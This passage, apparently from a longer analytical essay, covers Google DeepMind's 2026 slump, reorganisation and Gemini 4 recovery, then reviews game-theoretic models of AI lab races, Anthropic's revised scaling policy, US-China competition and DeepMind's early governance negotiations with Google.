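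Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from neglecting coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, were working on agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Coding turned out to matter well beyond programming, because the technology that lets an agent write software also lets it sort files or draft documents for an office worker. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve at coding and agents.

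Google made a late attempt to fix the problem by refreshing the model's training data at the end of June, but the results fell short, according to a Bloomberg report that eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target* summarises. Bloomberg also described Google's size as a problem, because DeepMind, the cloud business, Android and the consumer products all contribute to AI development, and coordinating them takes longer than it would at a smaller company. The merger had brought the model builders together, but Google still had to coordinate their work with its other businesses.

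Google also sells computing power to DeepMind's competitors. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of the TPUs Google ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, in addition to the hundreds of thousands Anthropic already rents. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, has explained this as what a "platform company" naturally does. He has a strong financial case. Kan and colleagues put Gemini's annual revenue at $12 billion in mid-2026, and expect outside AI customers to be worth about $200 billion a year to the cloud business by the end of 2027.

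These sales weaken the idea that a merger pools chips. Google pooled its researchers, but the merged lab had to compete for chips with paying customers, some of whom were its rivals. The effect on speed may still have been modest. Suppose the sales left DeepMind with a fifth fewer chips. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, the lab would work about 11% more slowly, and a six-month project would take roughly three weeks longer. That delay alone would not move a lab from a tie for first place to tenth in half a year.

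Google may also have less need to lead than its rivals. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that leading on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well from its chips, cloud and products without being at the frontier. A rich parent company can pay for a lab's recovery, but it may also face less financial pressure to keep the lab from falling behind.

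### Shazeer and Jumper leave

In one week in June 2026, Google lost two of its best-known researchers. Shazeer, by then a co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. A Fortune columnist who had interviewed Jumper many times doubted that he left mainly for money, and thought he must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. If so, a bonus would not have kept him at DeepMind.

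Other employees gave Nolan more ordinary explanations. Rivals were offering a lot of money, people wanted shares in companies about to go public, and they disliked being behind. One engineer who had long worked sixty-hour weeks said constant crunch burns people out. Some staff also objected to Google's contract with the Pentagon.

Google disputes that low morale delayed its models. It told Axios, for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. Both sides could be right, because every departure counts equally in attrition figures. Losing a co-lead of the main model does much more harm than losing a typical researcher, but it barely changes the attrition rate.

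The departures would matter less to the world than to Google, because Shazeer and Jumper continued frontier research elsewhere and the field did not lose any discoveries they would make. If there had been only one lab, they would have had to give up frontier research when they left.

### The reorganisation of 5 August

Google announced the changes in two memos to staff. Pichai wrote that the company had to accelerate its work and stay focused on the frontier. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for thirteen years and had started its deep learning team, would run the lab as a senior vice president and report to Pichai. He would be responsible for Gemini, longer-range frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. Hassabis told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". As chair, he would remain in London, advise Kavukcuoglu, and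 spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also runs. A spokesperson told Kenrick Cai of Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports.

In the same memo Pichai announced that Dean was leaving after twenty-seven years. Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Its other founders are Quoc Le, Dean's long-time programming partner Sanjay Ghemawat, and Oriol Vinyals, another co-lead of Gemini. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Nolan reported that Dean told The New York Times that outside a public company the founders could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Google said that Dean's and Hassabis's moves were unconnected, though it announced them together.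 Kavukcuoglu was now the only Gemini leader still in place.

Many staff saw the changes as a loss of independence. DeepMind used to have its own chief executive, but now a senior vice president ran it from Google's headquarters in Mountain View. One engineer called this a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Reuters reached a similar conclusion in *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a story published in The Business Times, after speaking to seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Two sources said that Google was moving some teams from DeepMind to the parent company. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on AI, had already told hundreds of employees in April that the lab must move faster.

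The Financial Times described a transfer of control from London to California, citing about a dozen current and former employees and others close to the company. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* summarises the report, and a longer Chinese summary, 机器之心's *谷歌AI重组* (2026), adds that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View the year before and works next to Brin, who has no formal executive post. It also quotes a friend of Hassabis, who said Hassabis was relieved and excited. He did not have to move to America, and he kept a good deal of influence.

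Google denied that power was moving to Mountain View. A spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. The Information argued that the staff were overreacting, because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day and Hassabis would remain its public face.

A lab's reporting line is stronger evidence of its independence than the location of its office. If Pichai wants Gemini to serve search, he can now tell the person who runs Gemini, without going through a chief executive of DeepMind. That may well help the lab deliver what Google wants faster, but it doesn't help Google choose the right priorities, and the neglect of coding was a mistake in choosing priorities.

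Six weeks later, on 16 September, the lab launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate about AGI that has no part in running Gemini. Its three directors are Hassabis, James Manyika, a senior Google executive whose job includes overseeing research, and Legg, who also edits it (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The launch essay lists cyberattacks, biological risks and the loss of control over self-improving systems among the directors' concerns. Authors may come from outside Google and may disagree with each other, and the institute warns readers not to take their essays as "Google's official view". Hassabis can use the institute to argue for a slower approach, while Kavukcuoglu has instructions to accelerate.

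### Gemini 4 against its rivals

Two days after the reorganisation, Kan and colleagues declared that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its chance of leading again had "dropped to zero". They blamed a slow and timid culture that new managers would not change. It took less than three months for Google to prove them wrong. Artificial Analysis tested each of the main Gemini 4 models as it appeared:

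- **Argon, 30 September.** It scored 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and put Google back among the top three labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30 on the same scale. Google gave Argon to selected users first and opened it to everyone on 13 October, the date of the announcement by Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*.
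- **Carbon, 28 October.** It took first place with 59 points on a new version of the index, so the score is not comparable with Argon's 53. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives it the top score in four of the nine tests, with particular strength in science and factual knowledge. At standard prices it cost $7.76 per task, less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $10.04 but more than GPT-6 Astra at $6.25.
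- **Neon, 18 November.** It scored 61, when Carbon stood at 60, and came third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) notes that it was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

Google went from tenth place to first in about eight weeks, then lost the lead within another three. In mid-November it was still first on Arena, which ranks models by blind votes. The safest description is that Google was level with the other two leaders at the end of 2026 and that none of the three could hold a lead for long.

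The most striking improvement was in coding. On Terminal-Bench, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Argon scored 57%, against about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Carbon ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, and Neon roughly matched both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task or less. Google also reported that its engineers who used Argon submitted over 35% more code written by agents and had to reverse nearly a third fewer changes (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, 2026).

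On the day Google unveiled Argon, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found it disappointing in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg this was inaccurate. Mills points out that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks, which is a fair reason to be cautious about any single score. But a gain this large across different tests, including private ones, would be hard to get that way.

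The merger turned a research lab into the place where Google makes its AI products, and by December the lab was releasing far more than language models. 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), whose title calls DeepMind an "AI product factory", lists agent-building tools, voice-cloning software, a video editor and a virtual-world generator, all announced within a few weeks.

### How much the merger explains

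The dates make it hard to credit Gemini 4 to the August reorganisation. Google unveiled Argon only eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over, and it had said before then that it was already training Gemini 4. Hassabis mentioned the model's progress in his farewell memo. If The Information is right that Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day, he led it through both the failure of Gemini 3.5 Pro and the success of its successor.

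The 2023 merger is just as hard to assess, because so much else changed around the same time. ChatGPT had frightened Google, which had started to spend heavily. By 2026 Google was on track to spend $190 billion in a year, and its free cash flow had turned negative. Brin had also come back. Google's choices about what to work on, some better than others, seem to have affected its ranking more than its structure did. The merged lab remained a single lab while it went from first in November 2025 to tenth in September 2026 and back to first in October.

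A second lab would have given Google another chance to spot the importance of coding, but only if the two labs had decided their priorities independently. The engineer says Google overlooked coding because it was defending search and chasing ChatGPT. Those were the parent company's worries. Separate owners matter more here than separate teams, because two labs that answered to Pichai would probably have shared those worries, just as DeepMind and Brain were both cautious about releasing chatbots in 2022.

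Google also learned from its rivals what it had gotten wrong. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public was far more tolerant of a chatbot's mistakes than Google had assumed, which Google learned by watching people use OpenAI's. It learned the value of coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in much the same way. If Google had been the only frontier lab, a small Flash model would have been the best in the world in early September 2026 instead of the tenth best, and hardly anyone outside the company would have known how much better it could have been.

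## Does having fewer labs make development safer?

Google's rivals showed it what it had missed, but they also made it hurry. People who want fewer labs think this hurry is the main danger. Researchers have mostly studied the question with mathematical models of races, because they can't test it by counting AI catastrophes. In all the models, competition can push labs into taking risks they would rather avoid. The models differ on how much the number of labs matters, and only one comes close to describing a merger.

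### A race that rewards carelessness

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

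Two other quantities matter, μ and enmity (*e*). When μ is large, the differences in skill between teams are large compared with what a team gains by skimping on safety. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The three researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds danger, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

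s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. The second team could win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning this way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

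Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

- Teams know only their own capability: 1 − nμ / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ / [(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.
- Teams know everybody's capability: 1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] if μ is below e. Otherwise the formula has an extra term, + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)μⁿ].

The table applies these formulas with enmity at its maximum of 1.

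| Whose capability teams know | μ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Their own | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Nobody's | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 10 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 10 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

Extra teams always add danger when skill counts for little, but they make the race safer when skill counts for a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Public benchmarks show today's labs roughly how capable their rivals are, although labs also have unreleased models, so the rows in which teams know everybody's capability are probably the closest to the real industry. In those rows, an extra team always adds danger because it makes a close second place more likely.

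### What the model implies for a merger

In the model, a team with no rivals cannot lose, so it would choose complete safety and the chance of disaster would be zero. With μ = 1 and every team's capability known, going from five teams to two reduces that chance only from 83% to 67%, while going from two to one reduces it from 67% to zero. This result depends on the assumption that any team that wants complete safety can have it, but a real lab could misjudge what it had built even if it were in no hurry.

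If some rivals remain, a merger can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on which labs merge. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and that *e* = 1. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the two followers merged and reached 0.8, the leader's advantage would shrink to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90%. If the leader instead absorbed the second lab and reached 1.0, it would be 0.5 ahead of the remaining lab and the chance would fall to 50%.

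Reducing hostility between labs can improve safety as much as reducing the number of labs. In the formula for teams that know nothing, only the product of enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) matters, so halving either has the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, building trust and sharing discoveries as ways to reduce enmity.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that the winner will give away part of its profits, which makes losing less painful. Suppose the winner gives away half, and labs value a donated dollar at 60% of one they keep. Under the paper's formula, enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625. For three labs with μ = 1 that know each other's capabilities, this lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 61%. Going from three labs to two instead would lower it only to 67%. The pledge works only if the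 labs believe the winner would pay, even though it might by then be the most powerful company in the world.

### Three labs over eighteen months

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level only once, so the model can't be used to estimate the benefit of a delay, but Gan's model can. When three labs race in Gan's model, they take 18 months to get from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When a common rule sets the share of compute each lab may use for research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%.

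Danger comes from running a powerful model, which adds some risk every month, and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both. With Gan's numbers, a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Slower labs spend more months exposed to danger, but they know more by the time the most dangerous models arrive. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge reduces the danger more than the extra exposure increases it. If labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

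Gan measures total danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, from which the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would reduce *H* by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (a measure of impatience), π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the threshold is just *r*, or 0.25%, so racing labs reject many delays that would benefit all of them.

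Much of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If every lab arrives a month earlier, nobody's odds change, so labs under a common rule don't have this reason to hurry. The rest comes from the hazard externality, which is that each of three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. In Gan's baseline, removing the contest alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 12%, and removing the externality alone would reduce it to 33%. The two problems make each other worse, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take bigger risks for the same prize.

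Fewer labs would race less. Two labs would take nearly 28 months to finish, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put all the compute they could into research and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. With only one lab (*N* = 1), the threshold falls to *r*, so that lab would go as slowly as labs under a common rule.

These figures assume that, at a given pace, the total danger is the same however many labs there are. Gan also considers cases where each lab adds its own full share of danger, much as each project in the urn argument adds another draw. Each lab may then slow down a little as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

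These results don't describe a merger, because when a lab disappears in Gan's model, its chips disappear too. A merged lab would keep those chips and could use them to go faster or to do more safety research. The model does not show which it would choose.

### Openness and one-sided restraint

In Gan's model, labs that published every finding about capabilities immediately would go as slowly as labs under a common rule. Publishing would end the contest and remove the externality. Each lab's research would speed up every lab equally, so its benefit from earlier arrival would be proportional to the danger it bore. In reality, labs would publish late or keep some work private, which would restore part of the contest. Foreign labs could also read whatever they published.

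Gan's result seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice* because teams learn different things in the two models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, they learn only how far ahead or behind they are, and knowing more usually makes them less careful. In Gan's model, they get each other's discoveries, so no team has a lead.

If only one of the three labs cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its two rivals reduce the share of compute they spend on research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The same limit on all three labs would reduce the chance nearly four times as much. Few boards would agree to cut research alone, because their lab would finish about four years after the others and, by Gan's formula for the contest, its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%.

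Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also helps less than it appears to. If every lab had to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would take the extra compute from serving customers and also put more into research. The chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

Gan assumed most of the important inputs. The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, which means the model cannot be evidence that real labs race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would reduce it to about 4%, which is still a large improvement but smaller in percentage points.

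The 69-month figure is also hard to take literally. Labs would put only 0.06% of their compute into research for almost six years, while their total compute doubled every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold. It is unclear who would pay for those chips. A rule that could delay AI by at most a year is easier to imagine, and the best such rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

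### Dividing up the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to modelling a merger, because it also covers the case where a fixed pool of resources is divided among more or fewer firms. In the model, each firm splits its share between speed and safety. When more firms divide the pool, more of it goes into speed, which raises the chance that AGI is disastrous if somebody builds it. Consolidating the same resources in fewer firms shifts them towards safety and lowers that chance.

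They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a rival's catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

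The number of firms affects what a government should do about chips. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With many firms it also makes AGI more dangerous, but with few firms it can make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous after a merger, even if it would have made AGI safer before.

Having fewer labs is not always safer in this model, either. If a cautious government-backed lab entered the race, its private competitors might become more careful in response. The three economists also think one company can slow its rivals by making a believable commitment to caution. In Gan's example above, the rivals also slow down, but not enough to make up for the one lab's sacrifice, and they might even speed up if the prize were smaller.

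### The same two labs can race or wait

The number of labs may matter less than what each expects the others to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a steady speed *g*. The firms are safe unless the more advanced one is above the threshold, in which case both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

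They compare an effective hazard, λ, which summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold, with two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent joint restraint from the threshold is not an equilibrium.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

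In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. The two firms could settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety research, and both would do better keeping pace. But if both are racing, a firm that is slightly ahead would lose about 1.5% of its value by slowing down while its rival kept racing, and even that small loss is enough to stop it from slowing down.

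Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rose to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms that would have raced might stop. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm whose rivals see its models only after release can race in private and gain a lead before they notice. For some levels of danger, firms will hold back only if the delay before rivals notice is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside labs, such as METR, could shorten it.

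They never vary the number of firms, so they do not show that two labs are safer than five. A merger that left two secretive labs could be less safe than having several labs that could inspect each other.

An older model suggests that pressure to cut corners is a problem only within a certain range of risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated developers who copy whichever strategy does best. When careless developers work 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, developers choose safety without regulation if carelessness leads to a setback more than about 78% of the time. Below 33%, they are collectively better off being careless. In between, they would all prefer safety but end up careless. The model measures welfare by the developers' payoffs, though, and the public might set the lower threshold elsewhere.

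### ChatGPT and the end of slow releases

The chatbot race intensified without a sudden jump in the number of labs. By Mallaby's account, OpenAI dropped its usual caution and rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022 because it had heard that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one, but the rumour of a release was false. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Google merged its two labs the same month.

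A false rumour could make OpenAI hurry only because labs hide their plans. If OpenAI had been able to check what Anthropic intended, it would have had less reason to hurry. This fits what Fudenberg and Koh say about hidden capabilities. It is also an argument for a single lab, which would have no rivals to hear rumours about.

But OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Google Brain all existed before ChatGPT. Its release mainly raised the prize they thought they could win, by showing that an early chatbot could be worth a great deal. In Gan's model, cutting the winner's prize from half the industry's value to a quarter would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Going from three labs to two would reduce it by slightly less. A government worried about racing could therefore consider the size of the prize as well as the number of competitors. For instance, it could tax very large profits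 or make it easy for customers to switch.

Release dates are also imperfect evidence about safety. If a model is too weak to do much harm, an early release lets users find its faults while they are still easy to fix. The more worrying change is that once one lab had gained so much by moving first, the others had reason to think they would lose ground by waiting, including when the next model was more dangerous.

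### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's experience is a more direct test of whether one lab can hold back alone. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of capability and the precautions each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the precautions in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment.

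Competition was one of the main reasons Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

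Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked, with new measures for transparency and accountability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, outside review, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Outsiders can learn more from such reports than from a promise that a lab has never had to keep, but a report does not stop a training run.

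A personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But one reader in the LessWrong discussion of the post quoted an earlier statement that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and thought it would be odd if this had silently excluded cases in which other labs carried on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless.

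Both sides have a point. There was a warning, but a promise to pause is useful mainly because others rely on it. If a lab can withdraw the promise when keeping it becomes a burden, rivals have little reason to slow down, and the lab cannot make the believable commitment that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. The episode therefore supports the view that voluntary restraint by one lab is fragile.

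This does not mean that labs have to merge. A rule that bound all of them would have addressed both of Anthropic's complaints, which were about competitors and the absence of regulation. A conditional promise might also have lasted longer. Anthropic could promise to pause if OpenAI and Google did, provided that somebody could check whether they had. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can hold back for as long as the other does and start racing if the other stops holding back.

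### Races to the top

Some people hope that competition will make labs safer, because each will try to outdo the others on safety. The best evidence for this is the spread of scaling policies. According to GovAI, such policies served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. A company that publishes a detailed policy gives legislators something to copy and makes it harder for its competitors to claim that nobody could comply. A single lab could also publish a policy, but it would have no rival to show that a stricter one was workable.

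The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these work in the long term.

Labs probably compete on safety most where customers can see the difference. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data. It gains much less from choosing a lab that has cut the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by a percentage point, because it would share that benefit with everybody else. So a race to the top may improve reliability and security but do little about the dangers that worry people who want a single lab. Anthropic kept the reports and reviews, which its rivals could easily copy, and gave up the promise to pause, which could have made it fall behind.

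Competing labs can also support regulation. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. That July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a similar statement. Bueno de Mesquita does not think this requires unusual virtue. A company may want a rule for everyone because it would like to take more care but would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone. Critics suspect that established companies want rules that would keep newcomers out. Both motives could be present, but supporting a rule that slowed the leading labs would be better evidence of concern about safety than supporting one that mainly burdened small labs.

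### Merging Western labs would leave China

In *Racing to the Precipice* and in Gan's model, a lab with no rivals has no reason to race, but a merger of Western labs would still leave rivals in China. The usual argument for racing, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts it, is that if we don't build it, they will. The merged lab could still make that argument about China, and the competition might become more hostile.

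The formula for teams that know nothing about each other's capability shows how this could cancel the benefit. With three Western labs, one Chinese lab, μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. Merging the Western labs would leave two competitors and, if enmity stayed the same, reduce the chance to zero. But if the merger turned a commercial contest into a national one and doubled enmity to 1, the chance would be 50% again.

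Governments might see such a merger as the start of a military programme. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They warn that a race between the United States and China could go wrong in three ways. The United States might lose. The race might lead to war, because each government would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or both countries might neglect safety and lose control of the AI.

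Only a race between states carries a risk of war. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missiles, so each side might misjudge how strong the other is. A government that feared a rival's AI could soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers might also strike before it lost the ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure, but leaders who wrongly believed it could might still strike.

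Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a Western national project meant to beat China could help provoke it into racing. Two of the three had earlier argued, in *Against Racing to AGI*, that international cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of winning at much less risk. Rendall and colleagues also quote the opposing view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

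Supporters of a merger can reply that a larger lead gives a lab more time for safety work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, so doubling its lead doubles its safety level. A merged Western lab could spend the extra months testing. Three separate labs could not easily do this, even if all were far ahead of China, because they would still be racing each other.

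The reply works if the merger doesn't make China speed up. Suppose the Western labs would reach a dangerous level of capability in 18 months and China in 30. Even if the Western labs stopped racing each other, they would have only 12 months for safety work before China caught up. By the earlier calculation from Gan's equation, pooling three labs' chips would save about 5.5 months, giving a merged lab about 17.5 months. But if the merger frightened China into moving faster and it reached that level in month 24, the merged lab would have only about 11.5 months. That is slightly less time than the separate labs would have had, though the merged lab would have a bigger research programme.

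So the extra chips gain time only if the merger brings China's arrival forward by less than five and a half months. If Rendall and colleagues have judged China correctly, it could work a good deal faster than it does now, though a shortage of advanced chips might hold it back. Ending the race between Western labs could still be worthwhile, but a common rule could also end it, and might look less like preparation for a fight.

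## DeepMind's negotiations with Google over who would control it

Researchers who want to slow down need their lab's owner to agree, whether there is one lab or several rivals. The hope that one careful team would build AGI therefore depended partly on whether that team could hold its owner to a promise. DeepMind spent about seven years trying to get lasting promises from Google.

### What Google promised in 2014

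At the start of 2014, Musk, Facebook and Google were all possible buyers for DeepMind. Musk lacked the computers, and Facebook offered more money than Google, but DeepMind sold to Google for about $500 million. Hassabis told Fortune that the founders knew "in some ways we were sort of underselling". He cared more about reaching AGI sooner than about the price, and Google had enormous computing power. He also told Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, that DeepMind might be the most important company Google had ever bought.

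As a condition of the sale, the founders got Google to promise that nobody would ever use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported. They also insisted on an ethics and safety board, Suleyman recalled in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. He saw the board as a first step towards wider public oversight.

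DeepMind's bargaining position was strongest just before it signed, when it could still sell to someone else. Afterwards Google owned DeepMind and could make any decision the contract didn't settle or assign to another party, a power economists call residual control. This power matters more for AGI than for most purchases because nobody in 2014 could have listed the decisions that would come up. A contract can ban weapons work, but somebody still has to decide whether selling cloud services to a defence ministry counts, or when a new kind of model is safe enough to release.

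Enforcing the promises would also have been difficult. A wholly owned company is unlikely to sue its owner. The founders might have been able to sue as the sellers, depending on the contract's wording, but they now worked for Google, and a court would have struggled to calculate damages for a broken promise about weapons. Members of the public, whom the promise was meant to protect, were not parties to the contract.

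The safety board achieved little. Neither Google nor DeepMind would say who belonged to it, so outsiders could not judge its work. Two people who attended its meeting at SpaceX in August 2015 later backed a competitor. The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal structure.

### Project Mario

Mallaby described this attempt, known as Project Mario, in an excerpt from his book that the magazine Colossus published in March 2026. The attempt came at a promising time because Google was reorganising itself in 2015 under a new holding company, Alphabet, which would own Google and several separately run businesses. DeepMind could leave Google and become one of those businesses.

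The offer in 2015 was a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. If the board decided by simple majority, Alphabet and DeepMind would each need two of the outside members to reach the required five votes. This was a large concession by Alphabet, which as the owner could otherwise do as it liked.

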